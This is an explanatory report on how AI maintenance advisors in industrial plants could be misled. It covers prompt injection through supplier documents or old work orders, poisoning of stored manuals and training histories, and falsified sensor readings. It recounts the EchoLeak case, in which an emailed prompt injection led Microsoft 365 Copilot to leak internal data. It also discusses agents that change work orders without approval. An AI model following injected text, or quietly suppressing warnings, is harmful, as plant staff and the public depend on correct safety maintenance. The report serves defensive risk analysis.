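# Adversarial manipulation of AI advisors in industrial control workflows

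## AI advisors in industrial plants and three ways to mislead them

Refineries, power stations, water works and chemical factories run their machinery through industrial control systems (ICS), which consist of the sensors, controllers, networks and operator screens that keep a physical process within set limits. These systems are part of a plant's operational technology (OT), which is all computing that monitors or changes physical equipment, as opposed to office IT. Some plants are now adding AI advisors, which read sensor data, alarms, manuals and repair records. They recommend what staff should inspect, repair or shut down, or draft the paperwork for staff to approve.

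Much of this advice concerns maintenance. Maintenance staff can't look inside every machine every day, so they use records and warnings to decide which ones to check. If that information is wrong for long enough, the plant ends up running on worn-out equipment. An attacker who could manipulate the advice might therefore damage a plant without sending any commands to a valve. How likely that is depends at least as much on the plant's staff and physical equipment as on the AI.

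### One recommendation, from sensor to machine

For example, a plant might have two identical pumps that supply cooling water to a reactor. Pump A runs while pump B is on standby in case A stops. The reactor's contents give off heat, so the process overheats if the water stops flowing.

In December 2007, a reactor like the one in the imaginary two-pump plant destroyed T2 Laboratories, a small chemical manufacturer in Jacksonville, Florida, killing four people and injuring 32. The accident involved no attacker or AI system. Ten minutes before the reactor burst, the operator had asked a colleague to phone the owners about a cooling problem. *T2 Laboratories, Inc. Runaway Reaction* (2009), by the US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), gives insufficient cooling as the only credible cause. T2's cooling was less protected than the two-pump plant's. The water came from the city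 supply through one control valve, the operator had no backup supply within immediate reach, and employees told the investigators that the company ran cooling parts until they failed. The investigators listed a faulty temperature indication among the single faults that could have disabled the cooling.

Now suppose that a bearing in pump A starts to wear, and a vibration sensor on the pump measures the change. In much of the plant, sensor readings go to a controller. According to the September 2023 guide to OT security from NIST, the US standards institute, the controller compares a measurement with a target value, the set point, and sends commands to actuators such as valves, breakers and motors. A temperature controller on the reactor, for example, would let in more cooling water as the contents warm up. Such loops repeat at intervals of milliseconds to minutes, without human intervention.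 In our example, people and software can look at the vibration reading, but no control loop uses it.

Operators follow the process on a human-machine interface (HMI), a screen that shows the state of the equipment and lets them change set points. An alarm sounds or lights up when something needs their attention. exida's *Alarm Management*, a consultancy's summary of the alarm standards ISA-18.2 and IEC 62682, reserves the word "alarm" for a signal to the operator about a malfunction or abnormal condition that requires a timely response. A notice to an engineer or a maintenance technician doesn't count. According to *Why is alarm management an issue?*, from Britain's safety regulator HSE, every alarm should also have a defined response and leave the operator enough time to carry it out. Slow bearing wear seldom qualifies, because it calls for a repair in the coming weeks. It falls instead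 to the maintenance department, which uses the advisor for such problems.

The vibration reading meanwhile goes into a data historian, the archive in which a plant stores its measurements. The advisor reads from the archive or from a copy of it. The American and Australian cyber security agencies, CISA and ASD's ACSC, wrote guidance on AI in OT with partners in five other countries. According to this guidance, predictive models tend to work close to the process, in the layers from field devices up to site-wide supervision. Language models mostly work above those layers, in the business networks, on data that the plant exports. The agencies prefer designs that push data out of the plant and give the AI system no standing connection back in. This prevents the AI system from sending commands directly to the plant, but its recommendations can still get there through a person.

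An operator needs more knowledge than an alert provides to decide what work to do. *DiagnosticIQ* (De Silva, Patel and colleagues, 2026) gives a worked example from the air conditioning of a data centre. A facility manager writes a rule that raises an alert when, say, the temperature exceeds 80°F. The operator who receives the alert must decide whether to look for a blocked valve, a closed isolation valve, a slipping belt or vanes at the wrong angle. Only some of these faults fit the condition, and the rule doesn't specify which. An AI advisor helps by recommending what to inspect. For pump A, rising vibration might come from the bearing, a misaligned shaft or a loose mounting, and the advisor recommends that someone inspect the bearing within two weeks.

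A maintenance planner then decides whether to do the job, when, and with which crew and parts. The planner's decision becomes a work order, which specifies what technicians should do, to which machine, and when. Zhou and Patel (2026), in *An LLM-Agentic Framework for Intelligent Work Order Management in Industrial Maintenance*, list its fields: the equipment's number and location, a description of the task, the type of work, the priority of the job and of the machine, target and actual dates, labour hours and status. A mistake in almost any of these fields changes what happens on the plant floor. For example, the wrong equipment number sends the technician to pump B, and a priority set too low leaves the bearing in use for another month.

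The technician starts pump B, isolates pump A, replaces the bearing and closes the work order with a short note about what they found. The note goes into the records that the advisor will consult next time. Zhou and Patel, who work at IBM and built their advisor on data from 11 chillers (machines that cool water for buildings), found that staff had created many of the old work orders manually, without failure codes, and that the descriptions were full of jargon and sometimes incomplete. They had a language model sort these work orders into 137 standard codes before the advisor could analyse them. The path from sensor to machine is therefore a loop, and a good part of it consists of free text typed by many people.

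### Numbers and words

Two kinds of AI do the work, and they go wrong differently.

Numerical models take in measurements and output a number, often an estimate of a machine's remaining useful life (RUL), which is the time or number of cycles before it fails. If a pump bearing will fail on day *T*, its RUL on day *t* is *T* − *t*. Nobody knows *T* in advance, so the model estimates the RUL from recent readings, using what it learned from the histories of other machines. If the plant needs 30 days to get a part and a crew, the advisor recommends a repair once the estimate drops below 30 days. When the bearing has 20 days left but the model outputs 60, nobody orders the repair in time, and an output of 10 when it has 300 days left leads a technician to take apart a healthy pump.

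A language model takes in text and produces text or program code. On its own it has no access to the plant, so developers connect it to a store of documents, from which it retrieves passages relevant to a question, and to tools, which are small programs it can call. Zhou and Patel's advisor writes a plan, writes and runs Python code that fetches work orders or counts alerts, reads the result, and repeats these steps until it has an answer. A second model reviews the attempt and can send it back with comments. In their tests, one small language model completed 72% of 36 maintenance requests without the extra rounds. Many of the failures were coding errors that produced no usable answer, and people notice that kind of failure.

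Advisors increasingly combine numerical models with language models. *AssetOpsBench* (Patel, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) presents a test system in which a coordinating program assigns work to four specialised agents, which handle sensor data, links between failure types and sensors, forecasting, and work orders. The system uses 2.3 million sensor readings from six machines and about 4,200 work orders from 11 years. *Industrial Agentic AI* (2026), a survey, describes maintenance agents that use remaining-life predictions to generate a schedule and line up spare parts, and assistants that answer questions from manuals and past work orders. In such a design, the language model receives a wrong number from the numerical model as if it were fact.

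One of Patel and colleagues' test cases is a request to forecast a chiller's energy use. The recorded power input is 0.0 for days because the chiller was off, so the right answer is that the data do not support a forecast. A dead sensor or tampering could also produce a row of zeros, and the readings alone might not be enough to tell these cases apart.

Advisors also make many mistakes without an attacker. De Silva and colleagues turned 118 expert rules into 6,690 multiple-choice questions about what to inspect or repair and put them to 29 language models. The best model averaged 73.6%. Nine practitioners averaged 45.0% in the human comparison, so the questions are hard, though a quiz is very different from a working plant. More worryingly, when the researchers inverted the conditions in the questions so that the original answer became wrong, the leading model still picked it 63% of the time.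 It seems to have recognised the rule without working out what it required. A false measurement can keep a rule from triggering in the first place, so a model's insensitivity to the stated conditions would be little protection against one. Experiments on attacks need a baseline like this, because if an advisor gives bad advice in a quarter of ordinary cases, an attack that produces bad advice in a third of cases has added little.

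### Planted text, poisoned data and falsified readings

The language model receives both its operators' instructions and the documents it retrieves as text, and it cannot reliably tell the two apart. An attacker can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in material the model reads so that the model treats it as an instruction. For pump A, that text might be in a supplier's document or a note in an old work order. A purely numerical RUL model reads no text, so prompt injection can affect it only through another program that does.

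Data poisoning is the corruption of the data a model learns from or the stored reference material it consults. If someone relabels the histories of failed bearings as healthy, a model trained on them may learn to overlook the early signs of failure. If someone changes the maintenance interval in the stored copy of the pump manual, the advisor may quote the wrong interval to everyone who asks. Prompt injection can also involve a doctored document, but it works by inserting instructions that change what the model does. A model that consults a poisoned reference still does its job properly, but with a false fact.

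A falsified reading is a sensor value or alarm that someone has altered so that it no longer reflects the state of the equipment. It can mislead the advisor even when the model, its training and its documents are intact. If an attacker changes only the exported copy that the advisor reads, the operator's screen still displays the true value, and a suspicious planner can compare the two. If the false value enters at the sensor, the screen, the archive and the advisor all receive the same false value.

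These routes also require different access. Outsiders such as suppliers and contractors routinely and legitimately send text to a company. Altering a live measurement usually requires access to the control network or physical access to the instrument, and an attacker with either may have more direct ways to do damage than misleading a maintenance planner.

Whichever route the attacker takes, the harm comes in one of three forms.

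| Harmful result | With the two pumps | What staff would notice |
|---|---|---|
| Suppression: a needed alarm, repair or shutdown does not happen | The worn bearing in pump A stays in service, or a fault in pump B goes unrepaired | Nothing, until a pump fails or does not start |
| Needless or hazardous work | A false alarm, meaning an urgent warning about healthy equipment, takes pump B out of service while pump A is the one about to fail | A technician opens the pump and finds nothing wrong |
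| The right work, done wrongly | The technician repairs the correct pump on time, with an unsuitable part or a wrong setting from the instructions | A completed work order that looks normal |

Suppression is the most worrying attack in this example because Pump B is on standby. A fault in a running pump shows up as noise, heat or lost flow, but an idle pump can be broken for months without anybody finding out. The only protection is the routine test or inspection that an advisor might recommend postponing. CISA and ASD's ACSC include a fictional assessment of an AI system for predicting generator failures, and the only risk it lists is that the plant might replace equipment prematurely. That is reasonable for a generator in a plant where wasted money is the main concern, but missing a failure is worse than replacing equipment too early when the pump keeps a reactor cool.

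Needless work can also do harm. While a technician has one pump apart, the plant depends on the other, and any repair could leave the machine worse than before.

### How much the advisor may do

An advisor that only recommends leaves the planner to write the work order. One that drafts actions fills in the work order and waits for approval. The planner then checks the order instead of writing it, and a tired planner can approve it without reading it carefully. An advisor that acts within limits carries out some actions on its own. For example, it might be allowed to move a routine inspection by a few days but not to take a cooling pump out of service. Designers can enforce such limits with a gate, a fixed program outside the AI model that approves, rejects or escalates a proposed action. Escalation means passing the decision to a human because a check failed or the evidence is doubtful.

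The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 *Artificial Intelligence Strategic Plan* has a similar scale for nuclear plants. At level 1, AI offers insight that would not affect plant safety, security or control. At level 2, it makes recommendations that could affect them, and a human vets and carries them out. At level 3, the machine decides and acts under human supervision, and at level 4 it does so without human intervention. Advisors that recommend and advisors that draft both fit level 2, so the scale doesn't distinguish between composing and checking. The level also depends on the equipment involved, so the same software is at level 1 when it schedules work on an office air conditioner and at level 2 when it schedules work on the reactor's cooling pump.

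NRC also distinguishes autonomy from automation. An automatic system follows rules that engineers fixed in advance, while an autonomous system learns from data when to act and what to do. When pump A stops and pump B starts because the water pressure has dropped, that is automation, and a misleading document cannot prevent pump B from starting.

CISA and ASD's ACSC advise plants to put the recommendations of passive AI through their existing procedure for approving changes. They urge caution with active AI that influences control directly, because problems can escalate before the operators know about them. They also say that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions". Whether a recommendation to postpone an inspection of pump B counts as a safety decision depends on what the pump is for. The maintenance office will see it as scheduling, so the planner,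 or whoever set up the advisor, has to know the pump's purpose.

### Between bad advice and an accident

Suppose an attacker gets the advisor to recommend leaving pump A's bearing for another six months. For this to cause damage, the planner must still accept the recommendation, and may reject it because the manufacturer's schedule differs or the last shift complained about the noise. The attack also fails if someone walking past the pump reports it. If the advice instead calls for work that would do damage, a technician has to carry it out without realising that the instructions make no sense for that machine.

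Then the bearing has to fail, and so do the plant's protection layers, which are independent safeguards between a fault and harm. In the example, pump B starts. If it doesn't, the reactor warms up and an alarm alerts the operator, who can cut the feed or open another water supply. The alarm layer is useful but weak. *Using Alarms As An Independent Layer of Protection*, a 2013 conference paper, points out that responding to an alarm is a manual action subject to human error, unlike the opening of a relief valve. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions* credits a low-integrity alarm function, the basic grade, with reducing risk by a factor of up to 10. Even when it works as intended, such a function should be expected to fail about one time in ten.

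If the operator doesn't respond, the safety instrumented system (SIS) should. When the process crosses predetermined limits, the SIS uses its own sensors, logic, and valves or switches to bring it to a safe state. NIST notes that plants often keep the SIS independent of the ordinary control system so that a failure in one does not spread to the other, and that historically the two were not connected. Some newer designs let the two systems exchange information. In the pump example, an SIS with its own temperature sensor would shut the reactor down regardless of what the advisor had recommended about the bearings.

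The last layer is the relief device, which lets pressure out before the vessel bursts. T2 had one, a disk that would rupture at 400 pounds per square inch. CSB concluded that at this setting a relief device of any size would probably have failed to save the reactor once the second, more violent reaction had begun. It also concluded that a setting of 75 would likely have prevented the disaster. A layer can therefore be installed and still give no protection against the accident that occurs.

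If the layers fail independently, the chance that they all fail together is the product of their individual chances, which is very small. Maintenance weakens that assumption, because the same department, perhaps with the same advisor, schedules the periodic testing of the standby pump, the temperature sensors, the shutdown valves and the relief device. An attacker who corrupts one recommendation about pump A achieves little if everything else in the plant works. Advice that was wrong in the same direction about several layers, over a year or two, would be more dangerous, and the attacker wouldn't need to break into the SIS.

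Studies of attacks on AI usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempted manipulations that produced the attacker's intended result under the study's own definition. Mostly that result is a changed output from a model, which is one link in the chain. If an attack changes the advice in eight attempts out of ten and the planner catches nine bad recommendations out of ten, eight attempts in a hundred reach the technician, and the protection layers still stand behind that. Each link therefore poses its own question to the evidence:

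- Can an attacker get text, data or false readings to the place where a real advisor would read them?
- Does the advice then change in the direction the attacker wanted, and by more than the advisor's ordinary errors would explain?
- Does the planner accept it, with the time, information and other duties that planners actually have?
- Does the technician carry it out on a real machine without noticing that something is wrong?
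- Do the standby equipment, the alarms, the SIS and the relief devices then fail as well, and could the same manipulation have weakened them beforehand?

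## Advisors in use: what they can read and do, and the rules that apply

Makers and plant operators have published a fair amount about their advisors, mostly in press releases, product pages and manuals. The products range from a search tool for nuclear paperwork to software that opens work orders by itself. A manual is decent evidence of what a product can do, because customers would notice a missing function, but a press release is much weaker evidence of how well the product does it.

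### Searching documents and forecasting alarms

The utility PG&E installed Neutron Enterprise, the most cautious of these products, at Diablo Canyon, California's only remaining nuclear power plant. According to The Markup's *For the First Time, Artificial Intelligence is Being Used* (2025), staff were using it in April 2025 only to search public documents from the NRC, the nuclear regulator. PG&E hoped to use it later that year to search and summarise the plant's own instructions and reports as well. The software runs on the site's own computers without cloud access, so that internal documents don't leave the plant. A PG&E vice president called it a "copilot", not a "decision-maker".

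Trey Lauderdale, who heads Atomic Canyon, the software's maker, considers the risk low because workers can go back to searching by hand if the AI finds nothing. That fallback helps when a search fails, but a wrong summary gives workers no reason to use it. The better protection is that summarizing a document doesn't change it, so anyone who opens the original reads the correct instruction. Keeping the system offline also makes it harder for outsiders to reach. It doesn't protect against a bad document that the plant loads itself, and the planned second stage involves many more of the plant's documents.

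Nuclearn, a competitor, also drafts text. *Working smarter in nuclear*, an interview with its founders in the trade magazine NEi, describes how nuclear staff use it to write and check procedures, search licensing archives and prepare for outages, the planned shutdowns in which a plant does most of its heavy maintenance. Staff review and edit the output before submitting it. One founder claims that the AI doesn't hallucinate, or make things up, because it retrieves real excerpts from verified documents. That claim is too strong, because retrieval reduces hallucination but doesn't eliminate it. Real excerpts also don't help if someone has poisoned the document. Users can click through to see which document and revision a statement came from, which is more useful against manipulation.

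Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant works much closer to the process. Honeywell built it on its distributed control system, the network of controllers and screens from which operators run a refinery. Honeywell (2025) announced in November that it was piloting the assistant at TotalEnergies' refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, starting in the delayed coking unit, where heat breaks down the heaviest part of crude oil. The assistant had forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before an alarm, which gave operators time to correct the process. Honeywell doesn't report how many forecasts were wrong, how many events the assistant missed or how long the pilot had run, so the five forecasts don't show how reliable the assistant is.

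In Honeywell's account, the operators take the corrective action. An operator in Port Arthur has about 12 minutes to question a forecast, compared with the two weeks the planner in the two-pump example has to question a recommendation about a bearing. A mistaken or manipulated forecast could therefore affect the process almost as quickly as a command, even though a person has to act on it.

### Who writes the work order

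Software for maintenance offices is moving from giving advice to changing records. Companies use IBM's Maximo to keep their equipment and maintenance records. According to IBM's announcement, Maximo's Condition Insight AI feature reads work orders, meter readings, time series, alerts and analyses of how each machine can fail. It then describes the machine's condition in plain language and recommends what to do. Because it takes in both measurements and free text, falsified readings, planted text and poisoned reference data could all affect it in principle.

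At the launch of Condition Insight, IBM said its AI would "soon" create or update work orders with minimal user intervention. The assistant in Maximo 9.2 can already do some of this on request. IBM's *Working smarter with agentic workflows in Maximo Assistant* lists changing a work order's status, creating follow-up work orders and creating service requests. Customers can also connect outside AI agents and let the assistant run their own automation scripts. IBM describes no built-in step in which a second person approves these changes, though customers may well add one or rely on the permissions that Maximo users already have.

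In the two-pump plant, wrongly changing the status of the work order for pump A's bearing to completed has the same effect as deciding not to replace the bearing, even though no planner made that decision.

In Oracle's documentation, which is more specific about who starts a change, a person requests each one. According to the *AI Agent* page for the Maintenance Work Order Builder, a user types a request with the asset number, type of work and priority, and the agent creates the work order. To change an existing order, the user must give its number and specify the fields to change, such as the priority or planned start date. The user can check the result by following a link to the record. The agent can't add or modify transactions for materials. Oracle restricts the agent to users with certain job roles, and recommends one work order transaction per session and a new session if the agent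 returns incorrect values.

A second Oracle agent, the Maintenance Advisor, uses uploaded manuals, how-to guides and the history of similar repairs to answer technicians' questions. If a plant uses both agents, the Maintenance Advisor could base its advice on a mistake that the first agent wrote into a work order months earlier.

SAP's *Maintenance Planner Agent* leaves more to the planner. It analyses real-time data and suggests changes to the maintenance schedule. SAP advertises a 40% increase in planners' productivity and a 1% reduction in unplanned downtime. If those figures are right, the product mostly helps planners get through more work and does little to prevent breakdowns. The figures don't measure whether planners who work faster still check each suggestion properly.

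In March 2025, Siemens launched two packages that combine Senseye, its software for predicting failures, with a language-model assistant for repairs (Siemens, 2025). Senseye runs in the cloud and takes data from older machines, data historians, new sensors and platforms that collect readings from connected devices. Siemens names the steelmaker BlueScope as a user. Siemens reports that the assistant's first pilots cut the time spent on reactive maintenance (repairs after a breakdown) by an average of 25%, but doesn't give the number of pilots.

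Siemens says another product, Asset Essentials, has AI features that "automatically trigger work orders". The customers in its case studies are a university, the City of Edinburgh and an aquarium, so they don't show that industrial plants use the feature. The software also flags work orders that seem to concern the same issue and consolidates them before anyone receives the job. This prevents wasted trips, but if two people report different faults on one pump and the software mistakes them for duplicates, one of the faults may drop off the list.

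None of these makers describes a maintenance advisor that sends commands to a valve or a motor. The closest product is another Siemens copilot, which drafts code for industrial controllers when an engineer asks. For the maintenance products, the practical limit on an attacker is how carefully people read the software's output, and the makers' documents contain almost nothing about that.

### How many plants use them

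The only adoption figures with a described method cover nuclear power in the United States. *AI in Nuclear Operations*, by the consulting firm ScottMadden, counts more than 60 AI deployments at more than 10 operators. The firm drew on utility interviews, vendor information, industry research and a survey with Idaho National Laboratory that finished in February 2026. A "deployment" can be a pilot, a tool in daily production or a general office assistant available to the whole company. Only a smaller group has reached production workflows. About 60% of the deployments are in active use but have no quantified operating benefit.

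This is a count of projects, so it doesn't show what share of plants use an advisor or what share of maintenance decisions involve one. ScottMadden also sells advice on adopting AI, so it has a reason to present adoption as well under way. That makes its finding about missing benefits more credible, although it sells help with that problem too. Nuclearn's founders claim that more than 50 facilities in the United States, Canada and Britain use its software, but some of them might use it only to sort expenses. The two figures probably overlap, so adding them would be a mistake. For refineries, factories and water works there are individual customers and pilots, such as Port Arthur, but no comparable count.

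Workers at a nuclear plant who notice something wrong write a condition report, and a screening committee decides how serious the problem is and who should deal with it. According to ScottMadden, AI can now classify these reports, recommend where to send them and pass the exceptions to people. ScottMadden suggests that plants ask whether every report still needs to reach the committee.

The risk of suppressed warnings depends more on whether the AI controls which reports people see than on whether it may write work orders. Human approval is a reasonable protection against needless work, since a planner can reject a bad draft. It is a much poorer protection against suppressed warnings, because a committee can't correct the classification of a report it never sees. Sampling some of the reports the software classed as minor would help, as would keeping the existing committee review for safety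 equipment.

### Reported attacks and the nearest known case

None of these makers and operators reports that anyone has manipulated its advisor, and their documents contain no confirmed case of physical harm. Security agencies are a better source for such cases than product announcements. Nine agencies, including the FBI and the NSA, wrote the joint guidance of 3 December 2025 on AI in OT, and they cite no such incident in setting out its principles. By contrast, several attacks on control systems without an AI advisor are on record.

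The lack of cases is weak evidence of safety, partly because few plants seem to rely on these advisors for routine decisions, so attackers have had few opportunities to succeed.

Manipulation is also hard to detect. When pump A's bearing fails after a postponed repair, investigators find a worn bearing, which doesn't show whether someone manipulated the advice. To discover that, they would need records of what the advisor read and recommended months earlier, and many plants may not keep them. A company that does find out has commercial and legal reasons to keep quiet. Reporting laws only partly solve this. The EU's NIS2 directive, for example, requires operators of essential services to notify the authorities of a significant incident within 72 hours, but these notifications don't normally become public. Outsiders therefore can't estimate how many cases go undetected or undisclosed, and the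 number could easily be zero.

The nearest well-documented case comes from ordinary office software. In June 2025 researchers at Aim Security disclosed a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. An outsider could send an employee an email containing a prompt injection. If Copilot later retrieved that email while answering a question, it could follow the outsider's instructions and send internal information out of the company. The employee didn't have to click on anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said it had affected no customers.

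EchoLeak showed that an attacker could get text to where a widely used commercial assistant would read it, even though the company behind the assistant has a large security staff. The attacker needed only an email address. This is partial evidence about maintenance advisors, which also retrieve text that other people wrote, though a supplier's manual usually passes through more hands than an email does before it enters the system. EchoLeak exposed data, which is harmful as soon as it happens, whereas bad maintenance advice still has to get past the staff and the protection layers. The researchers demonstrated a weakness and did not report a real attack, so the case doesn't show how often criminals use this route.

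### The guidance of 3 December 2025

Under the four principles in CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), plants should understand AI and its risks, consider whether a particular use in OT is justified, set up governance and testing, and build in oversight and fail-safes. In its own summary, NSA (2025) states the second principle more bluntly: plants should integrate AI only when clear benefits outweigh the risks. Operators of the nuclear deployments that have no measured benefit would have trouble showing that they meet this test, although a document search tool carries little risk.

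The guidance covers deliberate manipulation only briefly. The agencies give prompt injection as an example of a risk specific to AI and refer readers to general measures, such as secure development and thorough testing, but offer no defence designed for it. They cover data poisoning in slightly more detail. They advise plants to protect their OT datasets against intentional and accidental poisoning, include it when considering how an attacker might proceed, and monitor the AI system for signs of manipulation. They also call for controls on who can view or change training data, including vendors with remote access.

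The advice on oversight is more practical. Humans remain responsible for safety, and the agencies want staff to be able to check the AI against something else, such as another sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. For pump A, that could mean sending someone to listen to the bearing. The agencies also warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills to run the equipment without it, and they tell operators to compare the number of false positives with the number of real faults. Suppose one machine in 100 has a fault, and the advisor catches it but also flags 5% of the healthy ones. It will then flag about six machines, five of which are fine, and a crew that keeps opening healthy machines will soon start to doubt the warnings.

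The agencies give an example of how to monitor an advisor that predicts maintenance and can only read plant data. The plant logs all inputs and outputs with timestamps, checks the predictions for statistical outliers, shows the results on operators' existing screens and has security testers probe the system regularly. The log is probably the most valuable part, since investigators could use it to reconstruct what the advisor had read. Outlier detection should catch a sudden absurd prediction, but it is less likely to catch a wrong one that looks ordinary, such as a prediction that a failing pump is healthy.

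In this guidance, fail-safes are measures that let the plant carry on without the AI. Operators should define thresholds at which a system reverts to conventional automation or manual work, know how to bypass or replace the AI, and add its failures to their existing safety procedures and incident plans. They should also ask vendors for a way to switch AI features off, and for notice if a vendor discovers signs that its product can give improper advice. These measures depend on somebody noticing a problem. A refinery can return to its normal alarms within minutes if the assistant crashes, but an assistant that gives bad recommendations without any obvious fault won't cross a threshold unless the plant measures the quality of its advice.

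The guidance is based on expert judgement. Its only worked assessment is the fictional one about the generator, its notes refer mainly to definitions, standards and other guidance, and the agencies provide no measurements of how well their recommendations work. BP, Australian infrastructure operators and several security vendors contributed. The vendors know the field and also benefit from concern about it. The agencies predict that "AI-enabled attacks" will increase as more organisations deploy AI, but the phrase seems to refer to attacks that use AI rather than attacks on an AI advisor. Much of the advice is ordinary good practice for OT and is probably sound for that reason. The agencies state that following it is voluntary.

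### Rules that bind

The EU's AI Act is mandatory, but its main duties apply to high-risk systems, and the advisor in the two-pump plant may not be one. High-risk systems include AI intended as a safety component in the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity, in road traffic or in critical digital infrastructure. Chemical plants and refineries are not on that list. AI in such a plant can still be high-risk if it is a safety component of a product, such as machinery or pressure equipment, that must undergo outside assessment under other EU law.

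Much therefore depends on the term "safety component", which under the Act covers a component that performs a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property. An engineer could reasonably argue that a maintenance advisor at a waterworks is a safety component if it schedules the tests of the only backup pump, though a vendor would probably describe it as productivity software.

Where the Act applies, it requires roughly what the agencies only recommend. Makers of high-risk systems must build in automatic logging and human oversight, take account of people's tendency to trust a machine's output too much, and protect the system against data poisoning and inputs designed to cause errors. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, including serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. The 2024 text applies these duties from 2 August 2026 to the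 listed uses and from 2 August 2027 to AI in regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so the date that applies to a given plant depends on whether that amendment is in force.

The EU Machinery Regulation applies to machines from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers must make sure that connecting another device to a machine doesn't create a hazard, and that safety-related control systems can withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts to cause one. Safety components that use machine learning and change their own behaviour need an outside assessment. These would include a learning system that stops a press when a hand comes too close. The regulation generally wouldn't cover an advisor that a plant buys separately to advise on when the press needs servicing.

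American nuclear plants have no separate AI rule. In June 2023, the NRC began reviewing its regulations and more than 500 regulatory guides, which explain acceptable ways to comply. It concluded in October 2024 that the framework was generally sufficient for AI, though more guidance might help in some areas. NEi reported that the Southwest Research Institute, which did the underlying analysis, found potential gaps in 71 guides. Some of these guides assume that a human operator or technician carries out a task. An advisor that leaves the task to a human is consistent with that assumption, but software that decides which condition reports a committee sees is less so, because it takes over part of a job that people used to do.

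Oversight of the more limited tools is partly voluntary. The Markup reported that Atomic Canyon briefed the NRC about its Diablo Canyon project on its own initiative. The state-appointed committee that reviews the plant's safety first learned of the project from the media. The committee then took part in two fact-finding visits and had no safety concerns, which seems reasonable for a system that only searched documents.

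At American refineries and chemical plants, the process safety management standard from OSHA, the federal workplace safety agency, may do more to prevent suppression than anything written about AI. The standard dates from 1992 and covers processes with large quantities of listed hazardous chemicals. Employers must inspect and test pumps, alarms, emergency shutdown systems and relief devices as often as manufacturers' recommendations and good engineering practice require. An advisor's suggestion to skip a test doesn't change that duty, and a planner who knows the rule has a firm reason to refuse. But the planner needs the right interval to check the suggestion against, and may well look it up in the same stored manual that the advisor uses.

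## Case reports of attacks on industrial control systems

Nobody has published an investigation of an attack on a plant's AI advisor, but investigators have described attacks on the control systems that would supply data to one. Six cases are documented well enough to compare: the sewage releases at Maroochy in Australia (2000), the Stuxnet malware in an Iranian uranium plant (disclosed in 2010), the attack on Ukraine's power grid (2015), the TRITON attack on a Saudi plant's safety system (2017), an incident at the waterworks in Oldsmar, Florida (2021), and the attacks on Polish energy sites (December 2025). The Oldsmar incident may not have been an attack. The cases help answer two questions about AI advisors: whether attackers can give staff a false picture of a real plant, and whether the protection layers keep working when attackers interfere.

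### Faults that staff blamed on contractors

Early in 2000, the sewage network of Maroochy Shire, a district of about 120,000 people north of Brisbane, began to malfunction. Pumps did not run when they should have, alarms failed to reach the central computer, and the computer lost contact with some of the 142 pumping stations it controlled by radio. Vitek Boden had caused the faults. He had supervised the system's installation for a contractor, Hunter Watertech, and the council had then refused him a job. Abrams and Weiss, in *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study*, use the court record to describe how Boden drove around the district sending radio messages that the network accepted as genuine. The messages altered data at the pumping stations, and on the last night they disabled the alarms at four of them.

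About 800,000 litres of raw sewage, roughly 2% of what the network treated in a day, ran into parks, rivers and the grounds of a hotel. It killed marine life and turned a creek black. The central computer could no longer control the network properly, so technicians travelled to the affected stations and corrected the faults by hand. This was expensive, but it probably prevented larger spills.

Staff were slow to suspect an attack, understandably, because the system had been installed recently. Robert Stringfellow, the engineer in charge, later said it was easier at first to blame installation errors. According to Computerwoche's *Utility hack led to security overhaul*, the operations coordinator, Mark Tripcony, said staff had suspected poorly implemented software or a neighbouring control system. They reinstalled all the software, but the settings kept changing in ways the system couldn't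 have produced on its own.

A Hunter Watertech employee named Yager then recorded the radio traffic, and the corrupting messages seemed to come from pumping station 14. Yager went there and found the station working properly, with no signs of tampering. He gave the station a new number, so that any further message from number 14 had to be false. The intruder soon switched to another number, but by then Yager had good evidence that a person was responsible. By 23 April the police had Boden under surveillance, and that night they stopped the car and found a laptop, a radio and one of the network's control computers.

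The evidence against Boden included the equipment in the car and weeks of recordings, but he argued in court that malfunctions or employees' mistakes could have produced some of the messages. The jury convicted him on 30 counts, and the judge sentenced him to two years in prison. According to Queensland Judgments, an online collection of court decisions, the appeal court considered whether the evidence supported the verdicts, set aside six of the convictions and left the sentence in place.

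An AI advisor at Maroochy would have read the same alarm log as the staff, along with their repair notes. For several weeks those notes presumably gave the installation or the software as the cause of the problems, so the advisor would have had good reason to recommend more checks of both. The recorded radio traffic and the visit to the station provided the information that solved the case, and neither was part of those records.

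Staff at a Polish heating plant made much the same mistake 25 years later. At about 7 a.m. on 29 December 2025, the steam turbine and the water treatment system stopped at the plant, which supplies heat to about 50,000 people. Maintenance work was under way, so staff assumed an error by the contractor's engineers and reported the event to the authorities for information only. CERT Polska is one of Poland's national teams for responding to computer incidents. Its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident* reports that, according to the plant's staff, attackers had stopped the controllers and set passwords that prevented anyone from restarting them.

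The operators limited the damage by resetting the controllers to their factory settings and loading backup copies of the programs. They began at about 7:30, while the attackers remained in the network until after ten. The outage was short and no customer lost heat or electricity. However, the reset also deleted the controllers' logs, and the attackers wrecked the device they had used to get in. According to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*, investigators could reconstruct the attack only because one router ran older software that kept its event log through a reset.

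CERT Polska looked into the plant's report because it knew that other attacks had happened on the same day. The analysis took more than three months. CERT Polska recommends that companies report unexplained failures as well as confirmed attacks, which, as The Record points out, goes further than the EU's NIS2 directive requires.

This case is relevant to the software that sorts condition reports at some nuclear plants. A turbine that stops during a contractor's visit and restarts soon afterwards looks like a minor event with a known cause, and software trained on past reports would probably classify it that way, as the plant's staff did. CERT Polska reached a different conclusion because it had information from other sites, which a plant's AI advisor normally wouldn't have.

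The other attacks that day were larger but affected physical processes less. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes how attackers damaged the equipment that connects at least 30 wind and solar farms to the grid operator. The operator lost remote contact with the farms, but they kept generating electricity. At a larger heating plant, which supplies nearly half a million customers, the attackers tried to destroy the data on the company's computers, but security software blocked them.

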